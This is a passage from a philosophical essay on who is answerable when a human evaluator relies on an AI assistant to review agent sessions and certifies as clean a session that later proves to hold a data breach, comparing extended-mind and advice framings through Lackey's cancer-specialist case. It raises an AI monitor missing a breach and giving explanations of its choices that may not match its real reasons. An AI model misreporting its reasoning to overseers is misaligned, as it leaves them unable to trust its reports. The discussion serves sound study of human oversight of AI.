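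If the assistant was part of the evaluator's mind, she can't blame an adviser for her mistake. This view could be kinder to her than treating the assistant's output as advice, though it sounds harsher. People don't usually blame a driver who fails to see a cyclist because of an undiagnosed eye disease, but they do if he had ignored letters from his optician for years. By that standard, the evaluator's fault was failing to test the assistant, rather than missing session 2,417. The advice framing faults her for the same omission, so the two framings often agree about what she should have done.

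The two views differ more when the developer has changed the model. If the assistant was an adviser, the overseer should have noticed that someone had replaced it and checked the replacement. If it was part of her mind, she looks more like the victim of tampering, and the developer bears more responsibility.

Being answerable means being able to answer questions as well as taking the blame. Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer specialist who is off work when a patient's scans come back. A competent colleague reads them and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda passes this on to the patient. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey accepts that Matilda may know it, but thinks she still shouldn't assert it as an expert because she couldn't respond if the patient asked what the scans showed. The evaluator is in the same position if a customer asks her how she knows that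 session 2,417 was clean.

If the evaluator asks the assistant now why it didn't flag the session three months earlier, the reasons it gives might have nothing to do with why it didn't. This is a problem for a defender of the extended mind who says that she need only ask the assistant, just as Otto would open his notebook. Matilda could do better by reading the scans. The evaluator would have to read the log, and if she does that after the leak, she will find a breach in a session she certified as having none.

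She weighed nothing about most of the sessions, so "advice" is a poor description of how she used the AI's output. Treating the output as advice works better as a rule about what her job requires. An employer that adopts the rule can ask her at any time, without waiting for a leak, what she expected before she opened the summary, which sessions she chose herself, and where and why she departed from the assistant's recommendation. If she can't answer, she hasn't done her job, even if the database agent behaved perfectly.
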